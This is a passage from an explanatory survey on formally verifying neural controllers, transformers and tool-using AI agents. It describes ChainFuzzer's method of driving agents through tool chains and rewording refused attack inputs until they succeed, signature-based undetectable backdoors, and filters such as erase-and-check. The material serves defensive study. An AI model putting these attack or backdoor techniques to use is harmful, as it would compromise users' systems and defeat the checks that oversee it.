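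*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that searches for such combinations. The program first reads the code of the agent's tools to find those that pass their inputs to a dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database. It then works backwards to find other tools whose outputs could reach that operation, either directly or through a saved file. This produces a list of candidate chains, each ending in a possible failure.

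Next, ChainFuzzer has to make the agent follow a chain, which is difficult because a language model may choose different tools each time. It runs a first prompt, compares the agent's tool calls with the intended ones, and revises the prompt where they differ. On a sample of 200 chains, this raised the share of runs that completed the intended chain from 27% to 95%. Finally, ChainFuzzer inserts an attack input suited to the dangerous operation at the end of the chain and checks for an observable effect, such as a command having run. The language model often refuses these first inputs because they are openly malicious, so ChainFuzzer then tries them in other forms. In a comparison on 100 confirmed flaws, these variations raised the success rate from 18% to 89%.

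Wu and colleagues applied ChainFuzzer to 20 popular open-source agent applications with a total of 998 tools, using GPT-5.1 as the language model. ChainFuzzer identified 2,388 candidate chains. For 2,213 of them, it found prompts that made the agent follow the chain five times out of five. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of these needed more than one tool. The harmful input came from outside content, such as a web page, in 140 of the 365 cases and from the user in the other 225. The search took 68 hours, or about 3.4 hours per application.

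Wu and colleagues do not estimate how many vulnerabilities ChainFuzzer missed. The tool found no reliable prompt for 175 of the candidate chains, and the analysis that produced the candidates may have missed others. It checked for only five types of dangerous operation, so it would not detect an assistant sending a confidential file to the wrong colleague. The one application without a confirmed vulnerability may therefore still have some. Results can also depend on the test environment, since a flaw that sends data over the network will not show up if the network is blocked.

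### Failures that no efficient search can find

Better searches would find more failures, but there are some that no practical search can find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for some backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger.

Their general construction uses digital signatures, the technique that lets a computer check that a software update came from its maker. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. The person who plants the backdoor adds a signature check to an ordinary network, so that it treats one part of each input as a message and another as its signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives whatever output the planter chose. Otherwise, it gives the same output as the original network.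 The planter can hide a signature in very small changes to the input, so nearly any input can become a trigger.

To find a trigger, an input on which the modified network differs from the original, a tester would have to forge a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient search can do this, even with full knowledge of how the scheme works. An efficient tester will therefore see the modified network pass every test that the original passes. Seeing some triggers does not help anyone make new ones either.

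This result assumes that secure signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography does, and that the tester can only run the network. Someone who could read the weights might notice the signature check. For certain simple networks, Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result, in which even a tester with the weights and the training data cannot detect the backdoor. That proof needs more specialised assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, and it does not cover the transformers used in today's language models.

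A sound verifier would not certify the modified network, just as it would not certify the agent that fails on one prompt in 10⁵⁰, but it might also return "unknown" for the original network.

The theorem is about failures hidden on purpose. Accidental failures are often easier to find, because they tend to affect many similar inputs and leave signs that can guide a search. Red-teaming is therefore better evidence about accidental failures than about sabotage by someone with access to the training process.

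### Why red-teaming is still useful

Red-teaming can test requirements that nobody knows how to state formally. For example, a person reading the assistant's emails can recognise a rude one. People may disagree about borderline cases, but they can agree on many failures without first agreeing on a definition.

Red-teaming can also test the whole system as users encounter it, including the language model, the scaffold, the filters and the permissions. For example, 83% of the flaws ChainFuzzer found involved several tools, so a proof about the language model alone would not have revealed them.

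Finally, red-teaming produces examples that developers can act on. Each ChainFuzzer report includes the prompt, the sequence of tool calls and evidence of the harmful effect, so a developer can see where untrusted data entered and repeat the test after a repair. An "unknown" result from a verifier, by contrast, may not point to any problem.

The value of the repair depends on where the developer makes it. Three of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested relied on training the model on example attacks to help it resist new ones, but adaptive attacks beat these defences too. Wu and colleagues recommend changing the tools instead. If the developer replaces a tool that runs any command with one that runs only a few fixed commands, an attacker can no longer use that tool to run anything else, however the prompt is worded.

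## Neural controllers acting over time

A proof about a neural controller can cover a single decision or the combined effect of many. "If an intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises 'clear of conflict'" is a one-step property, which a verifier can check by analysing the network alone. "The two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other" is a property of the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's course and therefore the network's next input. To prove it, a verifier also needs the dynamics, the equations for how the aircraft move.

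### What the ten ACAS Xu properties cover

Katz and colleagues wrote ten one-step properties for the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which cover five possible previous advisories and nine settings for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The third property, φ₃, applies when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. With the distance ρ in feet, the angle θ to the intruder and the angle ψ between the two headings in radians, and the speeds in feet per second, this means:

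1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960.

For every such input, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, which would make it the advisory.

In 2017, checking φ₃ took about 11 minutes per network, but other properties took much longer. Proving that a single network advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away took 50 hours and more than half a million case splits. Property φ₁, which limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, took an average of 2.7 hours per network on 41 networks and timed out on the other four.

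The verification competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. Three tools now settle every instance within 116 seconds. In the 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues published, PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 instances, which appear to be φ₁ on the 45 networks. Some of the speedup comes from faster computers, but much of it comes from better bounds and splitting methods.

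At least 35 of the 47 known violations are of φ₂, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues later learned that ranking it worst was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, so the error in those cases was in the specification.

Even if all ten properties held everywhere, the aircraft could still collide. Under φ₃, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second, which moves the aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet in that time. If the two are at the same height, avoiding a collision depends on the advisories the network gave earlier. A network could also alternate between strong left and strong right turns. Each advisory would satisfy φ₃,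 but the aircraft would fly almost straight ahead. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the advisories prevents collisions.

Some aviation networks matter mainly for a single decision. The braking-distance network in Urban's example replaces a slower calculation of the distance an aircraft needs to stop. The aircraft should land only if the estimate is shorter than the runway, whose length is set to 2,500. The property is that landing is the right choice for every input in the given ranges.

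Interval analysis could not prove this, because its bounds allow an estimate of up to about 5,586. More than half of that comes from one neuron in the last hidden layer, without which the bound would be about 2,401 and the proof would succeed. The intervals allow this neuron to reach 191, which would require one neuron in the previous layer to be at its maximum while the other two were at zero, even though all three depend on the same inputs. Urban therefore moves on to a domain that keeps linear relations between neurons. A proof would still not show that the network's estimates match real braking distances.

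One-step proofs also work on larger aviation networks. Collins Aerospace contributed three networks, with between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters, that use 400 to 800 sensor readings to estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Seven tools settled all 62 properties, of which 45 hold. One type of property requires the estimate to move in the right direction when certain readings get worse.

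### Following the loop step by step

Reachability analysis extends over-approximation from one decision to many. For a system like ACAS Xu, it works as follows:

1. Choose a set of starting states, such as a range of positions, headings and speeds.
2. Bound the network's scores over the whole set, and list every advisory that could have the lowest score.
3. For each of these advisories, use the dynamics to compute a set that contains every state the aircraft could pass through before the next decision.
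4. If this set overlaps the forbidden region, stop without a proof. Otherwise, take the states possible at the next decision as the new starting set and go back to step 2.

Because every step over-approximates the set of reachable states, a successful analysis of ten decisions covers the first ten decisions of every run from the starting set, but none after that.

The third step has to cover the time between decisions, since two aircraft could be far apart at two consecutive decisions but very close in between. The second step can create many branches. If all five advisories remained possible each time, ten decisions would produce almost ten million sequences. Tools limit the branching by merging sets, which loses precision, or by starting from smaller sets, for which the network is more likely to have only one possible advisory.

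### How errors accumulate

Consider a cart with position *p* and velocity *v*, both between −1 and 1 at the start. A small network chooses the command *u*, and at each step

p′ = p + v, v′ = v + u, u = ReLU(−p − 2v) − ReLU(p + 2v).

The two ReLUs together give *u* = −*p* − 2*v*, so after one step the velocity is minus the position. The second step therefore takes the cart to zero, where it stops. The table compares the cart's true distance from zero with the limits that three analyses compute.

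| Step | True limit | Tightest boxes | Network and cart analysed separately with intervals | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 68 | 3.25 |

The boxes grow because of the wrapping effect. After one step, the possible pairs (*p*, *v*) lie on a diagonal line from (−2, 2) to (2, −2). The smallest box around this line is a square that also contains states the cart cannot reach, such as (2, 2), where it is two units out and still moving away. The next step moves these states further out, and the analysis draws a new box around them. The limit doubles at each step, even if the analysis always finds the tightest possible box.

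Analysing the network separately loosens the bounds further, because interval analysis then gives a range for *u* but ignores how *u* counteracts *v*. In the first step, *u* lies between −3 and 3, so the computed upper bound on *v* + *u* is 4, although the true limit is 2.

Zonotopes keep most of this relation, so only the error from the ReLUs accumulates, but the computed limit still grows by about 37% per step in the long run. Cutting the starting square into 100 smaller squares makes every box ten times narrower, but the doubling cancels this within four steps.

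A one-step proof can also help verify the closed loop. The competition's aircraft taxiing benchmark checks that a network's output stays close to a simple linear function of its inputs, so an analysis of the loop can replace the network with that function plus a small error. The original controller steers from camera images, so its designers put a second network in front of it that generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. This reduces the input to four numbers, but the proofs cover only images the second network can generate.

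### What reachability tools have proved

A separate annual competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for systems with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks, though not every tool attempted all 12. The table shows the best results.

| Benchmark | State variables | Decisions | Result |
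|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | Proved |
| Cart on a spring | 4 | 10 or 20 | Proved for all three controllers |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | Proved |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | Proved |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | Proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Proved |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 30 | Proved for both controllers |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 20 | One controller proved, one refuted |
| VerticalCAS | 3 | 10 | Some cases proved, some refuted |
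| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Refuted |
| Balancing a pole | 4 | 500 | Proved for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Unsolved |

These proofs can take a lot of computation and may cover only small sets of starting states. The unicycle starts inside a square 0.05 units wide. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour, while CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor property only after each starting range was cut to 1% of its width. For the pole-balancing task, CORA had to shrink each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, leaving less than 3% of the original set.

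In spacecraft docking, the simulated spacecraft behaved well, but proving this was difficult because the set of reachable states that CORA computed grew out of control. The network has only two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the property being verified, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft.

Training can make the loop easier to analyse. In the navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

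The result can also depend on how a tool models the control loop. Three tools proved the single pendulum property using a model in which each command is held until the next decision. The fourth, immrax, modelled the network as adjusting its command continuously and found a violation.

The closest benchmark to ACAS Xu is VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It has nine networks of 100 hidden neurons each and gives a new advisory every second. At the start, an intruder is 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The vertical gap must stay above 100 feet for the next ten seconds.

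A pilot can follow most advisories with more than one acceleration, and the full property covers every choice. With three options each second, there can be 59,049 sequences. The tools instead checked two fixed strategies. When the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, the property held for the two slower descents and failed for the two faster ones. When the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closest together, the property held only for the slowest descent.

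Most of these failures are weak evidence about the networks, because no controller could have satisfied the property from those states. At 28.5 feet per second, even a pilot who immediately used the strongest permitted upward acceleration would have a gap of less than 98 feet after two seconds. The same is true at 25.5 feet per second from the smallest starting gaps. The violations are also not near-collisions, since the aircraft are still horizontally separated for at least 15 seconds after the test ends. A useful proof therefore has to begin by identifying the states from which the aircraft can stay safe.

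### One check for all time

Control engineers call a set of such states a feasible region. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe it with a function *V* that is zero or negative inside the region and positive outside. The region must satisfy two conditions:

- **Constraint satisfaction:** every state with *V*(*x*) ≤ 0 is safe.
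- **Forward invariance:** if *V*(*x*) ≤ 0, then *V* is also zero or negative at the next state.

If the system starts inside the region, the second condition keeps it there after every step, and the first condition ensures that all those states are safe. The verifier only has to check a single step from every state in the region. Error doesn't accumulate because the verifier never computes a sequence of steps.

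For the cart, one suitable function is

V(p, v) = max(|p|, |p + v|) − 2.

Inside the region, |*p* + *v*| is at most 2. The next position is *p* + *v*, so it is also within 2 units of zero, and the next position and velocity always add to zero. Both parts of *V* therefore stay within their limits. The region contains the whole starting square, which proves that the cart never goes more than 2 units from zero. The boxes had given a limit of 16 after only four steps.

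A function that guarantees safety in this way is called a barrier certificate. A Lyapunov certificate can also show that the system settles at its target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. For the cart, |*p*| + 2|*p* + *v*| works because its next value is |*p* + *v*|. In continuous time, both certificates constrain the function's rate of change instead of comparing its values from one step to the next.

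Finding a certificate is usually much harder than it was for the cart, so researchers train a neural network to serve as the certificate. Yang and colleagues first train the network on sampled states, then search for states that violate the conditions and train it on those. When the search finds almost no more violations, they use a complete verifier, which either proves that the conditions hold or returns another counterexample for training.

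Counterexamples become very sparse and hard to find when there are many state variables. Training on them also tends to shrink the feasible region, which vanished altogether in some experiments. An empty region satisfies both conditions but is useless. Verification time typically grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and verifying one fairly small network for a system with four state variables took more than two hours. Yang and colleagues adapted the training to reduce each of these problems and obtained verified certificates for all nine of their control tasks.

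The verification competition's cersyve benchmark uses some of these tasks, with two to six state variables. Each instance combines the certificate, the controller and the dynamics in one network, so ordinary verifiers can check both conditions over an entire bounded state space. In 2026, three tools settled all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six. The benchmark includes certificates from before and after the final training, which probably explains why half were refuted. SuperSimple, which computes bounds without splitting, found all six violations but proved none of the other six instances.

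Another benchmark tests Lyapunov certificates for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables. Two tools solved all 80 instances, of which 68 hold. No other tool proved any of those 68. The benchmark models the quadrotor's dynamics with a small neural network, so these proofs depend on how accurately the network approximates the real dynamics.

A certificate can be approximate if its error has a proven limit. The exact value function gives the worst constraint value that the system will meet from each state, and it satisfies a differential equation. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) trains a network to solve this equation approximately, and a verifier then proves that the network's error stays below a fixed limit at every state and time considered. That limit makes it possible to compute a set containing every state from which the system could reach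 the forbidden region, so states outside the set are safe for the period considered.

### The scale of the proofs so far

The table gives the scale of some of the proofs about control and aviation systems in the two 2026 competitions. Verifiers also proved properties of single decisions by much larger networks that are not controllers, including an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

| System | Inputs or state variables | Network size | Time covered |
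|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 neurons | One decision |
| Aircraft component life | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 parameters | One decision |
| Quadrotor | 12, of which 6 vary at the start | 192 hidden neurons | 5 seconds, 50 decisions |
| Unicycle | 4 | 500 hidden neurons | 10 seconds, 50 decisions |
| Balancing a pole | 4 | Under 1,000 neurons | 10 seconds, 500 decisions |
| Cersyve control tasks | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 parameters | Unlimited |
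| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 275 parameters | Unlimited |

The proofs for limited times cover every state in a chosen starting set, while the proofs for unlimited times cover every state in the region the certificate defines, within a bounded state space. No controller in the 2026 ARCH-COMP benchmarks had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, and the tools proved and refuted almost exactly the same properties as in 2025.

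## Language models as the policy

A language model is a network with fixed weights, so the methods that verify small controllers apply to it in principle. In practice, proofs have covered small transformers, single parts of larger ones, and narrow sets of prompts.

### Prompts do not fill a box

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens, and real prompts can run to thousands. DeepPoly can cover far more images than that in a single analysis, because the images fill a box. Prompts are harder to cover because they don't fill one. A language model looks up each token in a table that gives its embedding, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019). The embeddings are separate points, so a box large enough to hold all of them consists mostly of points that match no token. An analysis of the box has to allow for whatever the network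 would do at those points.

### Attention and depth

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. To update one token, an attention head computes a query vector *q* from it, and a key vector *k*ⱼ and a value *v*ⱼ from each token *j* that it can draw on. Leaving out a fixed scaling factor, it then computes

sⱼ = q · kⱼ, aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₗ), output = Σ aⱼvⱼ.

The middle step, softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

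The scores are hard to bound because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, describe the usual approach, which places a flat plane above each product and another below it. If *q* and *k* are single numbers between −1 and 1, there are two natural planes to put above *qk*:

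q − k + 1 and k − q + 1.

At *q* = 1 and *k* = −1, the product is −1. The second plane gives exactly −1 there, but the first allows 3. At *q* = −1 and *k* = 1, the product is again −1, but the first plane gives −1 and the second allows 3. Keeping both planes for every product would make the number of combinations grow exponentially. Liu and colleagues avoid this by writing the smaller of two planes *A* and *B* as *A* − ReLU(*A* − *B*), which lets them use other researchers' methods for tightening bounds on ReLUs.

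Softmax further loosens the bounds if the analysis treats the attention weights separately. Suppose a head takes a weighted average of two tokens whose values are both 1, and each score lies between −1 and 1. The output is always 1, because the weights add up to 1. But each weight can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88, so interval analysis allows outputs from 0.24 to 1.76. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer kind of zonotope that keeps the sum of the weights at exactly 1.

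*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the products, not softmax, make an attention head hard to verify. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find the exact worst case in polynomial time. If the query and the keys both vary within boxes, the problem is NP-hard with as few as two tokens, and once the scores can move by more than a fixed amount, no efficient method can find even a good approximation. For small changes to the input, Ataei proves a limit on the error of his own method, and this limit shrinks by a factor of four when the size of the change halves. On every attention head of GPT-2 small, the method gave tighter bounds than CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

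These are bounds for one head at a time. GPT-2 small has 144 heads in 12 blocks, and errors in one block carry over into the next. If εₗ is the error bound after layer *l*, then, as *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out,

εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + δₗ,

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs and δₗ is the new error that the layer adds. If every Kₗ were 2, an initial error would grow 4,096-fold over 12 layers and about 10²⁴-fold over 80, even if the real errors mostly cancelled out.

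### Long answers and undefined requirements

One pass through a language model produces only a probability for each possible next token. Software draws a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of that length.

Drawing tokens at random also makes some claims about all cases false. The probabilities come from another softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero, apart from rounding. If the software draws from all the tokens, every possible text has some chance of appearing, so "the assistant never writes this sentence" is false for every sentence. The claim can only be true if the software restricts the choice, for example by always taking the most probable token. Otherwise, the claim has to be about how likely the sentence is, as in *Sound Probabilistic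 Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026).

A harder problem is that nobody has a formal definition of "honest" or "harmful". Whether an answer is honest depends on the facts and on what the model has learned about them, and whether it is harmful depends partly on who reads it. A developer could train a classifier to recognise harmful answers, then try to prove that it labels every answer the model gives as harmless. But the proof would cover only the classifier's labels, and the classifier may mislabel the most dangerous answers.

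Researchers usually avoid this problem by proving robustness instead. This works well for a classifier with two or three possible labels, but it is less useful for an assistant, because two answers can use different words and mean the same thing, while a single added "not" can reverse the meaning.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

The two vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The largest open-weight language models have more than a trillion, over ten million times as many. The transformers are also shallow and narrow by design, and they use a simpler step in place of layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each token's vector. Both networks label only about 60% of unaltered photographs correctly.

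Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties, whereas another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 hold. ACT's result is weak evidence because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images for which they could find an attack, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound tools. The organisers marked ten of ACT's results on other benchmarks as incorrect.

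α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than GPT-2 small has. The properties covered changes to randomly chosen pixels, ranging from one pixel to all 150,528 input values.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends less on its size than on how much its behaviour varies across the set of inputs. If the set allows only a slight change to one pixel, almost every ReLU stays on or stays off across the whole set, so the network is close to linear there, however many weights it has. The ACAS Xu networks have only 13,000 parameters, but the properties to be verified cover much wider ranges of inputs. If the set contains a single prompt, running a trillion-parameter model once with a deterministic rule for choosing tokens proves exactly what it will write in reply.

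Larger networks need more memory to analyse. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, standard bound-propagation tools have to fit all their matrices on one graphics processor. They adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread the work over several processors. This makes it possible to analyse larger networks, but does not in itself tighten the bounds.

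### Replacing words

Most proofs about text models concern small classifiers and changes to a few words. Liu and colleagues tested their method on ten models that classify text as positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a compact language model. In each of 1,400 tasks, they tried to prove that the label would stay the same when the embeddings of some words moved by up to a distance ε. For most tasks, their bounds were tighter than those of the best earlier method but took longer to compute.

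The distance ε is an imperfect stand-in for replacing a word with a synonym, since some synonyms lie further than ε from the original word, and most points within ε are not the embedding of any word.

Listing the permitted replacements avoids this problem, and for a single attention head Ataei shows how to find the exact worst case. Suppose each of 20 words has ten permitted versions, which gives 10²⁰ sentences. To find out whether the head's output can exceed some threshold *t*, multiply through by the sum in the softmax. The output exceeds *t* exactly when

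Σ exp(sⱼ)(vⱼ − t) > 0.

Once the query word is fixed, each of the other words affects only its own term, so the verifier can pick the best version of each word separately. It repeats this for all ten versions of the query word, computing about 2,000 terms per threshold instead of checking 10²⁰ sentences. The method does not extend to a second layer, because every token's vector entering that layer depends on all the words.

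Replacing a word also leaves the length of the prompt unchanged. If an attacker inserts a word, every later word moves to a new position, which changes the input to the network at each of those positions. Bounds on how far individual embeddings move do not cover insertions.

### Filters that check every deletion

Erase-and-check protects against inserted text without analysing any weights. It uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. Suppose an attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request to get it past the filter. The method runs the filter on the full prompt and on each version with the last 1 to 20 tokens removed. It blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

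The proof is short. If the attacker added 20 tokens or fewer, one of the versions is the original request, so the method blocks the attacked prompt whenever the filter detects the original as harmful. If the filter detects 95% of harmful requests, the method will block at least 95% of them after any attack of this kind, including new ones. The filter can be a network of any size.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add text. For a 100-token prompt and an attack of up to 20 tokens, the method needs 21 checks if the attacker can add text only at the end and about 1,800 if the attacker can insert one block anywhere. If the tokens can be scattered through the prompt, it needs more than 10²⁰.

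More checks also mean more false alarms. "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless, but without its last few tokens it becomes "How do I kill a". If each of 21 checks had an independent 1% chance of flagging a harmless prompt, the method would block 19% of harmless prompts.

The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewords the request or adds 21 tokens. The 95% figure is also an estimate from a sample of harmful requests, so it has the usual limits of sampled testing.

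### Boxes around sentences

safeNLP, the sentence-classification benchmark in the verification competition, is meant to cover reworded sentences. One of its two classifiers recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, which matters because European law requires chatbots to disclose this. The other recognises medical questions. Such a classifier could screen prompts before they reach a larger model.

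Casadio and colleagues, who proposed the benchmark, generated variants of each sentence that the classifier should recognise, keeping the meaning the same. They changed characters and words, and had a language model rephrase whole sentences. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, supplied the embeddings, which have 30 numbers in the benchmark. The researchers then drew the smallest box around the embeddings of each sentence's variants. The verifier must prove that the classifier, which has one hidden layer of 128 neurons, gives the right label everywhere in the box.

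The 662 violations that α,β-CROWN found are real points in the boxes where the classifier gives the wrong label, but some may not be the embedding of any sentence. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and the variants may lie near very few of them. A point that matches no sentence is still a counterexample to the mathematical property, but it doesn't show that the classifier mislabels any text.

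The proofs also have gaps. If a user phrases the question differently from all the variants, its embedding may fall outside the box. A sentence with a different meaning may fall inside the box, in which case the verifier has proved that the classifier mislabels it. Better bounds on the classifier cannot fix either problem, because both come from Sentence-BERT, which the proof does not cover.

### Proofs from understanding the network

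Another approach is to shorten the proof by first finding out how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. The transformers read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, so there are about 17 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all.

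The researchers examined the weights and found that the head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the one below it, then copies whichever number gets the most attention. They turned this explanation into programs that compute a lower limit on the network's accuracy over all inputs. The limit is valid even if the explanation is wrong, because the programs use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

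| Method | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how the head chooses | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for terms that share a number | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method works because the head's output is a weighted average. If the network is right on each simpler input with the same largest and last numbers, it is also right on their mixture.

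The shorter proofs gave weaker results because of what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small deviations from the explanation with no describable pattern. The actual deviations hardly affect the output, but approximating several weight matrices separately and assuming that the errors combined in the worst possible way made the error bound orders of magnitude too large and the proof useless.

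Sampling is much easier if the goal is only to estimate accuracy. Testing 59 random inputs without a failure is enough to show, with 95% confidence, that accuracy is at least 95%. The compact proof gives certainty, and it identifies a particular set of inputs on which the network never fails.

Later work has extended the idea to other networks, with weaker results on larger ones. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. They proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, three times faster than trying every input. Earlier researchers had proposed two different explanations of such networks, but neither led to a useful bound on accuracy.

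Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder. This is a second network that learns to represent activity in many layers as a combination of a few features. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gave a meaningful bound for individual layers but none for the whole model. One reason is that several features usually act on the same neuron at once. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total effect. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this to 80% but reduced accuracy modestly.

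*BlockCert* (2025) covers a larger model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. It replaces each block with a simpler substitute and combines the blocks' errors into an overall bound, using a theorem checked by the proof assistant Lean. Although the theorem is sound, the block errors are measured on sample prompts, so the bound could be wrong for a prompt that causes larger errors than any in the sample.

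*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026), by contrast, narrows the claim. It uses an automatic solver to check statements about a circuit (a small part of a transformer that handles one task) on a finite set of inputs for that task.

### Whether worst-case proofs are the right goal

Developers might get tight bounds on large models by changing the network as well as the verifier. Certified training already produces image classifiers that are much easier to verify, and a language model trained to have simpler internal mechanisms might allow shorter proofs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) suggests analysing transformers through automata, simple abstract machines whose abilities are well understood. A proof about an automaton would apply to the model only if someone could also bound the difference between the two.

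A serious objection is that certified training makes image classifiers less accurate, and few developers would accept the same loss in a language model.

A more basic objection is that the claims people most want to prove are probably false, as the attacks by Nasr and colleagues suggest. If some prompt makes the assistant follow a stranger's instructions, no sound verifier, however precise, can prove that none does. Critics therefore prefer to bound how often a model fails, or to limit what it can do rather than what it can write.

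As a compromise, Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical effect of unexplained noise instead of assuming that it combines in the worst possible way. This could give useful figures for much larger models. But an attacker looks for inputs on which the noise combines badly, so the estimate would be most reliable for ordinary use.

Critics of worst-case proofs seem to be right about the text that current general-purpose assistants produce. The case for these proofs is much better for small components with one narrow job, such as filters, because developers can write down what the component should do and retrain it until the bounds are tight enough.

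## Bounding what a tool-using agent can do, whatever the model outputs

A language model acts on the world only through its scaffold. A developer can therefore analyse only the scaffold and assume that the model may output any text.

Write *T*(*S*, *M*) for the set of runs that a scaffold *S* can produce with a model *M*, and let *A* be an imaginary component that may output any text at every step. Whatever *M* writes, *A* could have written too, so

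*T*(*S*, *M*) ⊆ *T*(*S*, *A*).

If every run in *T*(*S*, *A*) satisfies a property, so does every run of the real agent. This is the crudest possible over-approximation of the model, since it allows the model to output any value at all, but the scaffold's code still limits what those outputs can do. For example, no output can delete a file if none of the tools can.

Such a proof holds for a model of any size, whether or not the model has an undetectable backdoor, and it remains valid when the developer replaces the model.

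However, the bound holds only if every action passes through the scaffold. If a plug-in can open its own network connection, the agent can do things that the analysis did not cover. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes a runtime of the same name that puts each agent in a sandbox, where the operating system's kernel limits which files and networks the agent can reach. A supervisor outside the agent checks outgoing requests and holds the real passwords and access keys. A proof about such a system still assumes that the sandbox has no flaws.

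### An assistant with three tools

Suppose the office assistant can read the inbox, read company files and send email, and the company wants to prove that file contents never leave the company. Taken literally, this can't be proved for any assistant that can write to outsiders, because a model that may output anything could by chance reproduce a file it has never opened. The company could instead aim to prove that no text the model writes after reading a file can reach an outsider.

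The analysis only has to track whether the assistant has read a file yet. At the start, it has not. Its next call may be to any tool, so after one step it may or may not have read a file. Further steps add no new possibilities, so the analysis can stop there and still cover runs of any length.

If the assistant can email anyone, the analysis finds a run in which the assistant reads the payroll file and emails it to a stranger. The analysis cannot show whether the real model would ever do this, but adaptive attacks on language models succeed so often that dismissing the warning as a false alarm would be unwise.

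Now suppose the email tool rejects every address outside the company. No run sends anything to an outsider, so the property holds for every model, provided that none of the company's own addresses forwards mail elsewhere. But the assistant can no longer email a customer the office's opening hours. Blocking this harmless reply is a kind of false alarm, and it makes the assistant less useful.

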